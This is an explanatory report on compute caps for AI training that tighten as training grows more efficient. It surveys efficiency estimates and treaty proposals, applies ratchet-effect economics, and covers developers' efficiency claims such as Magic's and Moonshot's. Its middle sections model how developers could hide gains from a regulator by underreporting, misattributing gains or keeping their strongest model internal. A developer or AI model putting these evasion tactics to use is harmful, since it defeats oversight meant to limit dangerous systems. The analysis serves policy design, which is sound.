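# Incentives for AI developers to conceal or advertise efficiency gains under compute caps

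## What is a compute cap that tightens as training becomes more efficient?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Advocates would rather restrict dangerous abilities directly, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that nobody can know a model's abilities until it has been trained, whereas a regulator can limit computation in advance. Developers keep learning to train the same model with less computation, so a fixed cap that blocks the most capable systems this year may allow them in three years. Some proposals therefore let an authority lower the cap as methods improve, which makes it a ratcheting cap. No government has enacted a ratcheting cap and no treaty contains one, so claims about how developers would behave under it rest on their present conduct, experience in other regulated industries, or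 theoretical models.

A compute cap prohibits training runs above a set limit, which existing law does not do. European and Californian statutes use compute thresholds to attach duties to large training runs, but the runs remain legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends that design because computation tracks risk only roughly, so crossing a threshold should trigger further scrutiny.

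### Counting computation, and getting more from it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers that AI chips handle. A standard approximation for language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also uses this approximation. It gives about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros, for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars.

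An efficiency gain is a change in algorithms, data or training method that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. A threefold gain cuts the compute needed to one third. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency relative to a reference year.

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer finds a threefold efficiency gain. A model that used to require 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and was therefore illegal, now requires 10^24 and is legal. The developer runs no more operations than before, but its effective compute has tripled. To restore the original limit on capability, the regulator would have to know about the gain and cut the cap to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

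### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that the best available performance rises. A fixed compute cap does not stop either effect.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a sense of the size. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks, and then fitted a straight line:

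capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability improves with extra computation, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same recipe for every model size within a family, so differences in recipe could not affect the estimate. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

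By the same equation, a developer that cannot add compute would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year, though the range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier as a whole has been advancing by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At the central estimate of 0.3, a fixed cap would still allow more than half of the recent pace of progress.

Other estimates of the yearly gain fall both above and below sixfold. A much-cited 2024 study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its finding that the compute needed for fixed performance in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, halved every 8.4 months, or a gain of a little under threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of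 AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold with the data and model size held fixed. Anson Ho's best guess, in a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, is tenfold when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates differ mainly because some researchers count only better algorithms in pre-training, while others also count better data, later training and help from existing models. All of them also work from patchy records of what developers used, which adds to the differences.

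Past rates of efficiency improvement are an unreliable guide to how fast a cap would need to fall. Some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so part of the measured gain may come from using old inventions at larger scales, and a cap would end that part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability stagnates once compute stops growing, but also suggests that researchers under a lasting constraint might develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to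 some extent.

The rate still matters a lot. The table shows a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls each year by just enough to hold effective compute constant.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

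If a regulator assumed that training efficiency triples each year when it actually grows tenfold, then after three years the cap would allow about 37 times as much effective compute as the regulator intended.

A single rate for the whole industry would fit few developers. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models and found that, among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range turned compute into benchmark scores 41 times more efficiently than models near the bottom. These differences mattered less at the frontier, where the amount of compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. But a binding cap would hold the leading developers to the same amount of compute, so efficiency would account for much more of the difference between them.

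### How the proposals would lower the cap

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Further training of models that predate the treaty would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many such models are already public and can't be recalled. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could train only with prior approval, under inspection and using techniques from an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, they could train freely.

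This cap would constrain developers as soon as it took effect. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26. Scher and colleagues set the cap so low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. MIRI expects any such treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, and by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

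Under the draft, the treaty's technical body ordinarily changes the thresholds, and any member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto a change. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft has no formula tying the size of a cut to the size of an efficiency gain. The technical body would base its view partly on the training runs it monitors between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so developers' own filings would supply some of the evidence for lowering their limit. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

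Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposes a cap that starts a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany his 2025 essay, let a new international agency lower the cap "to compensate for better algorithms", or raise it if that proves safe. They do not specify how the agency would measure the improvement. Their counting rule is stricter than the usual one. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, known as distillation, the count includes the larger model's training. Without this rule, distillation can look like a very large efficiency gain. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. Aguirre's rule would not count this as a saving.

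*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) comes closest to proposing a true ratchet. An expert panel would revise the compute limit regularly, and the paper suggests that the panel lower it when a model reaches a given level of performance, on a broad set of evaluations, with less compute than the previous best. The paper leaves the choice of evaluations to further research and calls for a substantial safety margin until the science of measuring AI capabilities improves.

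Barnett explains that the cap has to fall because, if better methods bring a catastrophically dangerous model within it, it no longer prevents what it was meant to prevent. More efficient training also puts the same model within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and lowering the legal limit does not fix that. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden facilities becomes intractable before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones does. A tightening cap therefore delays the problem, and the length of the delay depends on the rate in the table above. At a tenfold yearly gain, a cap that began at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in two years. Scher and colleagues would require no monitoring below that level.

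### Whether a cap would stop the gains

A cap would seldom need to tighten if it also stopped the research that produces efficiency gains. The best evidence on whether it would is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, where the original paper gave enough detail, Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware they ran on.

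Many of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett studied needed very little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 25,000 times less than a cap of 10^24 would allow for a single run, and used one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, in several cases because they were faster ways to compute a mathematically identical result and could be checked without a full training run. Barnett also considered a strict limit on the research itself, and found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if total operations were held to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or if hardware were limited to eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

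The catalogue counts only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of confirming that a method holds up at scale, so innovation took more compute than the catalogue shows. It also omits any innovations that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. Among innovations that needed non-negligible compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, a trend that would bring the median to 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But researchers short of compute would presumably economise, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. Efficiency gains would therefore probably continue under a cap, perhaps more slowly and of a somewhat different kind.

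### What a developer may do about a gain

The developer in the earlier example, with a threefold gain under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, may keep its method from rivals, which is ordinary commercial secrecy. It can publish nothing and still tell the regulator in confidence that its runs now need a third of the compute. Such secrecy could explain the company-specific advantages that Mertens and colleagues measured, but so could better data and engineering.

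Concealment means keeping an efficiency gain from the regulator, whether or not rivals know about it. For example, a developer might accurately report a training run of 10^24 FLOP without mentioning that the resulting model matches one that would previously have required 3 × 10^24. Because the regulator doesn't learn of the gain, it leaves the cap unchanged.

A developer misreports when it makes a false statement, such as reporting a 1.5-fold efficiency gain when the true gain is threefold, crediting the model's strength to something the rules do not count, or understating the number of operations. The regulator may then lower the cap by too little while believing it has the facts.

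A developer may also choose not to look for efficiency gains. If the regulator will lower the cap to offset whatever the developer's researchers find, the developer can assign them to other work, which leaves nothing to hide and nothing for an inspector to discover. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the rules. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, from a treaty draft related to the one by Scher and colleagues, classes improvements in the efficiency of AI development as restricted research, so a developer that stops looking is complying. One that looks anyway and succeeds has a second reason to conceal the gain, because the research was forbidden. Under a cap with no such restriction, not looking would be a loss, because cheaper training would also have lowered the cost of models that nobody wants to ban.

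## What would a developer gain by hiding an efficiency gain?

A developer under a ratcheting cap would be in a similar position to factory managers in centrally planned economies. If a factory beat its target one year, planners set a harder one the next, so managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect and began to model it mathematically around 1980. Their models give a first idea of what concealment would be worth to an AI developer, but they rest on assumptions that fit a factory better than an AI company, and one of the differences matters a great deal.

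### Targets that follow performance

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a firm that plans over many years while a planner bases each new target partly on current performance. The firm knows this rule in advance, and the planner sticks to it. Producing more therefore earns the firm a larger reward now but raises its later targets.

A simple version of such a rule shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a firm earns a bonus b for each unit it produces above target, and the planner moves next year's target by a share λ of any overshoot or shortfall. The firm discounts future money at a rate r per year. If it produces one extra unit this year and then returns to normal, next year's target is higher by λ, and the increase fades over the following years as the firm falls short of it. The bonuses lost in those years add up to b × λ/(r + λ)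 in today's money. What is left of the reward for the extra unit is

b × r / (r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10% and a planner who raises the next target by half of any overshoot, the firm keeps a sixth of the bonus. A manager offered a dollar for extra output therefore behaves as if the offer were 17 cents. Even if the planner raises the target by only a tenth of the overshoot, the incentive is halved. The effect is weaker for an impatient firm. At a discount rate of 50%, a firm whose target rises by half the overshoot keeps half the bonus. AI developers may well be impatient, since a model that leads the market this year can be ordinary the next.

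*Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways managers can respond to such a rule. They may withhold effort or, where the target depends partly on what they tell their superiors, withhold information. An AI developer would withhold effort by not looking for efficiency gains, and information by concealing the gains it finds. The formula above covers effort, but explaining concealment requires a model in which the firm knows something the planner does not.

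### A regulator that cannot promise to ignore what it learns

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) supplied such a model and dropped the assumption that the planner sticks to a rule. The firm knows whether it is efficient or inefficient, but the planner knows only the probability that it is efficient. In each of two periods, the planner offers a lump sum plus a bonus per unit of output, and the firm decides how much to produce. After the first period, the planner updates that probability and sets a new scheme, choosing the one that is now best for the planner.

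Paying the firm more than necessary has a social cost in this model, so a planner that knows a firm is efficient leaves it no surplus. An uncertain planner has to offer terms on which even an inefficient firm would keep operating, and an efficient firm does well on those terms. The efficient firm would therefore like to pass for an inefficient one. To do so it must produce only as much as an inefficient firm would in the first period, which costs it some profit. It certainly hides if

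Δ ≤ δπ

where Δ is the first-period profit it gives up, π is the surplus it will earn in the second period if the planner has learned nothing, and δ is the weight it puts on the second period relative to the first.

The surplus π depends on how suspicious the planner is. If efficient firms usually reveal themselves, the planner assumes a firm with low output is truly inefficient and offers it generous terms, which makes pretending more profitable. Freixas and colleagues show that this creates a middle range between the conditions where all efficient firms hide and those where all reveal themselves. In that range, an efficient firm hides some of the time, just often enough to keep the planner suspicious. By the same logic, a compute regulator used to candid developers would be easier to deceive than a suspicious one.

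They also work through a case in which costs rise with the square of output. The profit a firm gives up by hiding its advantage then shrinks with the square of that advantage, while the surplus it gains later shrinks roughly in proportion to it. If the bonus is the same in both periods, a firm that would produce three times as much as the inefficient type at that bonus gives up about 67 cents now for each dollar of later surplus, while a firm that would produce only 10% more gives up 9 cents. A firm with a small advantage therefore loses little by hiding it, and will reveal it only if it cares very little about the future.

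*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) extends this analysis from two types of firm to a continuous range of efficiency, and shows that no first-period scheme makes every firm reveal its own level. Any firm can imitate one that is slightly less efficient. It gives up almost no profit by doing so, and the regulator then slightly underestimates it in the next period. AI developers also differ by degrees, and many efficiency gains are small. About a dozen gains of 10% compound to a threefold gain, and a developer could easily leave each of them out of its filings. But some gains are large. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, most of the improvement between an older design and today's came from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

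Both papers trace the problem to the regulator's freedom to act on what it learns. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could bind itself would offer the same scheme in both periods, and the ratchet effect would disappear. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner always does at least as well with such a commitment, because it could commit to whatever it would have done anyway. They give several reasons why planners still don't commit: a promise may not be believable, a successor may not feel bound by it, and a plan that covers every contingency is hard to write, especially when the planner expects to learn from other sources too.

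All of these reasons also apply to a compute regulator. In addition, promising to ignore every disclosed gain would defeat the purpose of a ratcheting cap, whereas a factory planner that ignores what it has learned pays too much for its output. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains no such promise.

Freixas and colleagues expected their argument to apply well beyond planned economies. They mention regulated firms whose prices fall after they cut costs, car makers under emissions rules, and efficient typists who soon get too much work. Nobody has yet tested the argument on AI developers.

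### What the cap would take back

A ratcheting cap can be written as

C = K / e

where C is the cap in FLOP, K is the effective compute the regulator is willing to permit, and e is the regulator's estimate of training efficiency relative to a reference year. Suppose K is 10^25 FLOP and the estimate is 1, so a developer may use 10^25 operations. It then finds a threefold gain.

If the developer hides the gain, the estimate stays at 1 and the cap stays at 10^25 FLOP, so the largest legal run now provides 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. If the developer discloses the gain and the regulator fully accounts for it, the estimate rises to 3, the cap falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest legal run again provides 10^25 effective FLOP. In general, a developer training at the limit gets effective compute equal to K times the ratio of its true efficiency to the regulator's estimate. Under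 this formula, a developer can exceed the permitted level without breaking the limit on operations only if it is more efficient than the regulator thinks.

A developer that discloses the gain still benefits, because it can train the permitted model with a third of the operations. At MIRI's figure of around $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, that saves almost $7 million on the training run. For a leading developer, this is small compared with the commercial value of a better model.

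The regulator might also take back only part of the gain. Pass-through is the share it takes back, measured on a logarithmic scale because each tripling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability. With a pass-through of one half, disclosing a threefold gain would lower the cap by a factor of 1.7, to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and leave the developer with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Some employers also use less than full pass-through. In a survey by Indjejikian and colleagues, well-performing firms rarely raised an earnings target after their managers had beaten the last one.

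### When hiding would pay

These pieces fit into a simple decision rule. A developer that cares only about money hides an efficiency gain if

v × s × ln(m) × L > A + pF

The left side is the value the developer protects by hiding the gain. The yearly value to the developer of one log unit of effective compute, an increase by a factor of about 2.7, is v. The size of the gain is m, or ln(m) in log units, so a threefold gain is 1.1 units. Pass-through is s. The detection lag, L, is the number of years from first use of the gain until the regulator learns of it from other evidence. After that, the cap falls as it would have after a disclosure.

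The costs of hiding are on the right side. A is the value of advertising the gain to customers, investors and recruits. A developer that hides the gain loses this value, assuming the regulator hears whatever the public hears. The expected penalty is pF, where p is the probability of a penalty and F is its size.

Suppose v is $200 million, the efficiency gain is threefold, pass-through is full and detection takes a year. Hiding the gain is then worth $220 million. If advertising it is worth $100 million and the expected penalty is $50 million, hiding costs $150 million, so the developer hides it. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured v or A for a real developer under a cap. The table changes one figure at a time.

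| Case | Value of hiding | Cost of hiding | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $220 million | $150 million | Hide |
| Pass-through of one half | $110 million | $150 million | Disclose |
| Detection lag of six months | $110 million | $150 million | Disclose |
| 1.5-fold gain | $81 million | $150 million | Disclose |
| Tenfold gain | $461 million | $150 million | Hide |
| Advertising worth $200 million | $220 million | $250 million | Disclose |
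| One log unit worth $1 billion a year | $1.1 billion | $150 million | Hide |

The gain from hiding depends on pass-through multiplied by detection lag, so a regulator can offset a high value of one by lowering the other. With the other base figures unchanged, the developer is indifferent when the product is about 0.68, with the lag measured in years. At full pass-through, that is a lag of roughly eight months. Penalties alone can also reverse the base case, but the expected penalty must rise from $50 million to $120 million. If the chance of a penalty is one in ten, the fine must rise from $500 million to $1.2 billion.

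The value of a log unit, v, depends on the cap. It is zero when the cap is far above anything a developer wants to train, so the developer has no reason to hide a gain, and it is high when the cap is well below what developers would otherwise use. At the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, about a hundredth of what the largest runs have probably used, v would be high for every leading developer from the first day. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would constrain few of them at first. The more a cap restrains developers, the more they gain by concealing efficiency gains, so a strict cap needs stronger enforcement than a loose one, all else being equal.

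In the table, developers disclose small gains and hide large ones, the reverse of what Laffont and Tirole's model would suggest. This happens because the table uses the same cost of hiding for gains of every size. In reality, a developer would rarely issue a press release about a 10% gain, and a regulator would be unlikely to notice one. By the rule, hiding a 10% gain is worth $19 million a year, so the developer hides it if its publicity value and the expected penalty are both close to zero. Developers might most readily disclose medium-sized gains, which are big enough to publicize and to leave traces but too small to transform the developer's position.

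In the basic ratchet models, a firm gains nothing by looking efficient, so it has no reason to advertise. Laffont and Tirole note that in a model by Bengt Holmström, a competitive market bases the agent's pay on past performance, so the agent tries to prove that he is efficient. An AI developer faces both such a market and a regulator, which is why A is on the opposite side of the rule from the value of hiding. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect in labour-market experiments, but a developer under a single worldwide treaty could not switch to another regulator.

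### Using a gain leaves evidence

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the manager of an efficient firm hides its efficiency by working less. Working less makes the firm's costs look ordinary to the regulator and also lets the manager benefit from the efficiency by enjoying more leisure.

An AI developer gets little from this sort of idleness. If it discovers a threefold gain and never uses it, the gain stays hidden but earns the developer nothing. The closest equivalent to the manager's leisure would be to use the method to train an ordinary model with a third of the operations, but an accurate report of the operations would then reveal the gain. To keep it hidden, the developer would have to overstate the operations, and its only reward would be the $7 million saving.

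The large reward comes from training a better model than the regulator meant to allow. The regulator can then compare how much computation went into the model with how capable it is. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a threefold efficiency gain adds about 0.18 units of capability at the same training compute, or about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If a developer reports 10^25 operations and releases a model four months ahead of what that much computation should produce, the regulator has grounds to ask why.

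Outsiders already infer efficiency gains from public models. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the small gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer one scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Epoch AI uses the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores to convert this difference into an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

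This weakens the case for concealment, though less than it may seem. Over five years, a twofold yearly gain compounds to 32-fold and a fivefold gain to more than 3,000-fold. A comparison with a range that wide can't reliably detect a threefold gain in a single training run. Across the studies that Epoch AI collected, estimates of the yearly gain run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, partly because some methods wrongly assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Mertens and colleagues found up to 41-fold differences between the models of one company, so a threefold improvement could look like ordinary variation. It would be easier to notice at the frontier, where compute explained most of the differences in performance.

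A developer under suspicion could also offer other explanations. It could say that its data improved, but that would mean admitting an efficiency gain under a rule that counts better data as one, as the usual definition of effective compute does. It could credit distillation from a larger model, which works as an excuse only if the rules don't count the larger model's training. Or it could say that it had tuned the model to the benchmarks and that the model is no better at anything else. Epoch AI treats such tuning as a real source of error in efficiency estimates, and a regulator would need tests the developer had not seen to rule it out.

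In the decision rule, evidence from released models shortens the detection lag and may also raise the probability of a penalty. But a regulator may have enough evidence to conclude that efficiency has risen, and to lower the cap, without being able to prove that the developer knew the size of the gain and withheld it. The developer then loses the benefit early but pays no fine. A developer that expects this has less to gain from hiding the improvement and less reason to fear a fine.

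Other developers' work also limits the detection lag. A developer with a threefold gain is about a year ahead if the industry becomes three times as efficient each year, and less than six months ahead if it becomes ten times as efficient. Once others publish or report a similar method, the regulator raises its estimate whether or not the first developer has disclosed its own. But if the others also conceal their gains, the regulator learns nothing from them and every developer's detection lag grows.

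A developer could escape most of this evidence by using the gain where nobody outside can see it. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock so as not to look too productive. Similarly, a developer could keep its best model for its own researchers and release a weaker one. The hidden model earns no sales, so a log unit of effective compute is worth less, but the detection lag may be much longer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that v is $200 million and the lag is six months for a public release, while v is $80 million and the lag is three years for internal use. Hiding the gain behind a public product is worth $110 million, less than the $150 million it costs. Hiding it in-house is worth $264 million. In this example, a regulator that monitors only released models would discourage concealment in products but give the developer a good reason to keep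 its strongest system internal.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the developer knows how disclosure will affect the cap, but in practice it would have to guess. Because the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto, a disclosure might lead to a full cut or to none. If the developer thinks these outcomes are equally likely, the expected pass-through is one half, and it would disclose if the other base figures stay the same. A developer that suspects the regulator will treat one gain as a sign of more to come, and cut the cap by more than the gain, would act as if pass-through were above one.

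Uncertainty about the regulator's response also gives the developer a reason to wait, because it can disclose the gain later but can't take a disclosure back. Comparing the expected values of hiding and disclosing at a single moment leaves out the value of being able to decide later. A penalty that grows with the length of the silence would offset this advantage.

A developer can also report only part of a gain, so its choice is less stark than the rule suggests. If it declares a threefold gain as 1.5-fold, it keeps a hidden twofold advantage, worth $139 million of the original $220 million in the base case, and still has an improvement to show customers and investors. A regulator that has just received a voluntary report may look less hard for the rest. This kind of misreporting resembles Laffont and Tirole's prediction that each firm will pose as a slightly less efficient one.

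Finally, the rule treats a company as a single person who cares about money. Concealment works only if the researchers who found the method, the engineers who use it, and the managers who sign the filings all stay silent. Some people work at AI companies because they worry about dangerous models, and they may think the cap ought to fall. If 30 people know about a hidden gain and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 45%. Such a report would end the detection lag and give the regulator evidence of intent, which a benchmark score can't provide. A developer could tell fewer people, but then it could use the method in fewer projects. Its leaders might also want the cap to work and be willing to give up the base case's $70 million margin to keep it accurate.

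## What do developers gain by advertising efficient training, and what do they keep secret?

No developer works under a ratcheting cap today, so a company can announce a more efficient way to train without losing permitted compute. It only has to weigh the publicity against the risk of helping its rivals. Developers' current behavior therefore helps us estimate A, the value of advertising in the decision rule above, and understand ordinary commercial secrecy, but it can't show how they would behave once an announcement could lower their cap.

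### Who pays for an efficiency claim

Investors fund companies that promise efficiency. Multiverse, which shrinks finished AI models, raised $570 million in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI model compression startup Multiverse raises $570M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reports that Subquadratic, a startup with a model meant to handle very long texts using far less computation, raised €26.8 million that spring. Neither sum measures what the efficiency claim was worth, because investors were also paying for a team and a product. They received shares in return, so the company's gain from the claim is only the better price it got for those shares. Both companies also mainly promise to make models cheaper to run, not cheaper to train.

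The best evidence that claims about training costs influence investors comes from the stock market. Marco Taboga (2026) compared market reactions to two Chinese models in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with very low reported training costs, investors concluded that the industry might need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in the period Taboga studied. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the main American indices fell by about as much as they had after R1, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%. The largest losses were at two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35%) and MiniMax (17%).

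Taboga interprets the first episode as news about what it costs to produce AI and the second as news that customers had one more strong supplier. Both periods overlapped with company earnings reports, and the second also overlapped with a re-escalating war, so Taboga doesn't attribute the falls to the releases alone. Moonshot announced a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency with K3, but Taboga doesn't count this as a claim comparable to DeepSeek's. The gain may have been too small to change anyone's forecast of chip demand. A market reaction also doesn't necessarily benefit the company behind the claim, since DeepSeek had no listed shares that could rise.

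Customers have less reason than investors to care how a developer trained its model. They pay for each token the model reads or writes, so they benefit from cheaper training only if it leads to a better model or a lower price. The price doesn't always fall: Moonshot trained K3 more efficiently but charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Taboga describes as frontier pricing. When Gartner's *First Take* advised companies in 2026 to consider the efficiency gains in a new DeepSeek model, it meant that the model did similar work at roughly a tenth of the running cost.

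There is less evidence on whether advertising efficiency helps with recruiting. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A company that can't match those salaries might instead attract researchers with the chance to work on unusually efficient training. In its job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Evals*, the coding startup Magic lists "frontier-scale pretraining" first when describing its approach. But this shows only what Magic thinks will attract people. It is unknown whether efficiency claims bring in better applicants or let developers pay them less.

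### Magic's fiftyfold claim

The largest training efficiency claim of 2026 is also Magic's. Its blog post *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer training operations. (A base model has been through pre-training but not the later stages.) The run cost around $0.5 million. Magic then used ten times as much compute, at a cost of about $4 million, to train a model that beat all the open base models in the comparison.

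DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is almost ten times the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Magic's run, at a fiftieth of DeepSeek's compute, would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a fifth of the cap, and would need only prior approval. To fully offset a fiftyfold efficiency gain, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

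Magic compared the models by how well they predict text they have not seen. It measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, where a lower score means better predictions. The company trained a series of models, each with roughly ten times the compute of the last, and fitted a curve through their scores. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute its own recipe would need to match each rival.

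For test material, Magic used its own code, private code it had acquired from other startups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions by Kimi K3 to private maths problems. It removed documents that overlapped with its training data. It also converted the test documents to text with different software from what it had used on the training data, because a model can learn one program's quirks and score better for that reason alone.

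These precautions matter because small differences in score become large differences in compute. On private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 bits per byte. Magic's last three models, each using ten times the compute of the one before, scored 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194, so the score improved by 0.020 and then by 0.008. An error of 0.004 in DeepSeek's score, or 2%, would change the compute multiple by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.2. Magic found faults in the open-source software it used to score rival models, and it asked Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, to check those scores on Fireworks' own system. Fireworks did not check the scores of Magic's models.

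The gain also varies widely by subject. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's recipe was 48 times as efficient on code, 21 times on maths papers, 120 times on computer science papers and 127 times on worked maths solutions. Some of this must come from the choice of training data, because Magic deliberately favours coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport. A regulator whose formula needs a single efficiency estimate could defend a cut from 10^24 FLOP to 5 × 10^22 or to 8 × 10^21, depending on which test it trusted. Scher and colleagues would not monitor training runs as small as the second figure.

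Two base models that predict text equally well may not be equally capable after later training turns them into assistants or coding agents. But how well a model predicts private text is a better measure of pre-training efficiency than most public benchmarks, because a developer can't easily tune a model to that text.

Magic says very little about its method. It attributes the gain to "tens of changes across model architecture, optimizer, training objective, and data curation", and adds that many ideas that help very small models don't help large ones. A competitor could learn from this that large savings are possible, but not how to reproduce them. A regulator setting a ratcheting cap would not need the method if it had a reliable figure for the gain, and Magic did publish a figure.

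### A smaller claim with more detail

Moonshot's claim for Kimi K3 is more modest and much better documented. The company announced on its Kimi website at launch that K3 had about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this measures how much a model improves for a given amount of compute. At launch, Moonshot had not disclosed the training data, the training methods or how many parameters the model uses for each token. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), followed eleven days later and said that the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

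The 47-page report also describes the design in detail, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* goes through the main changes. A standard model compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. K3 replaces three quarters of the layers that make these comparisons with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size and need less computation. Later layers can also directly use the output of much earlier ones. Most of K3 consists of 896 specialised sub-networks, but each token passes through only 16 of them, so the model can be very large without a matching rise in operations per token.

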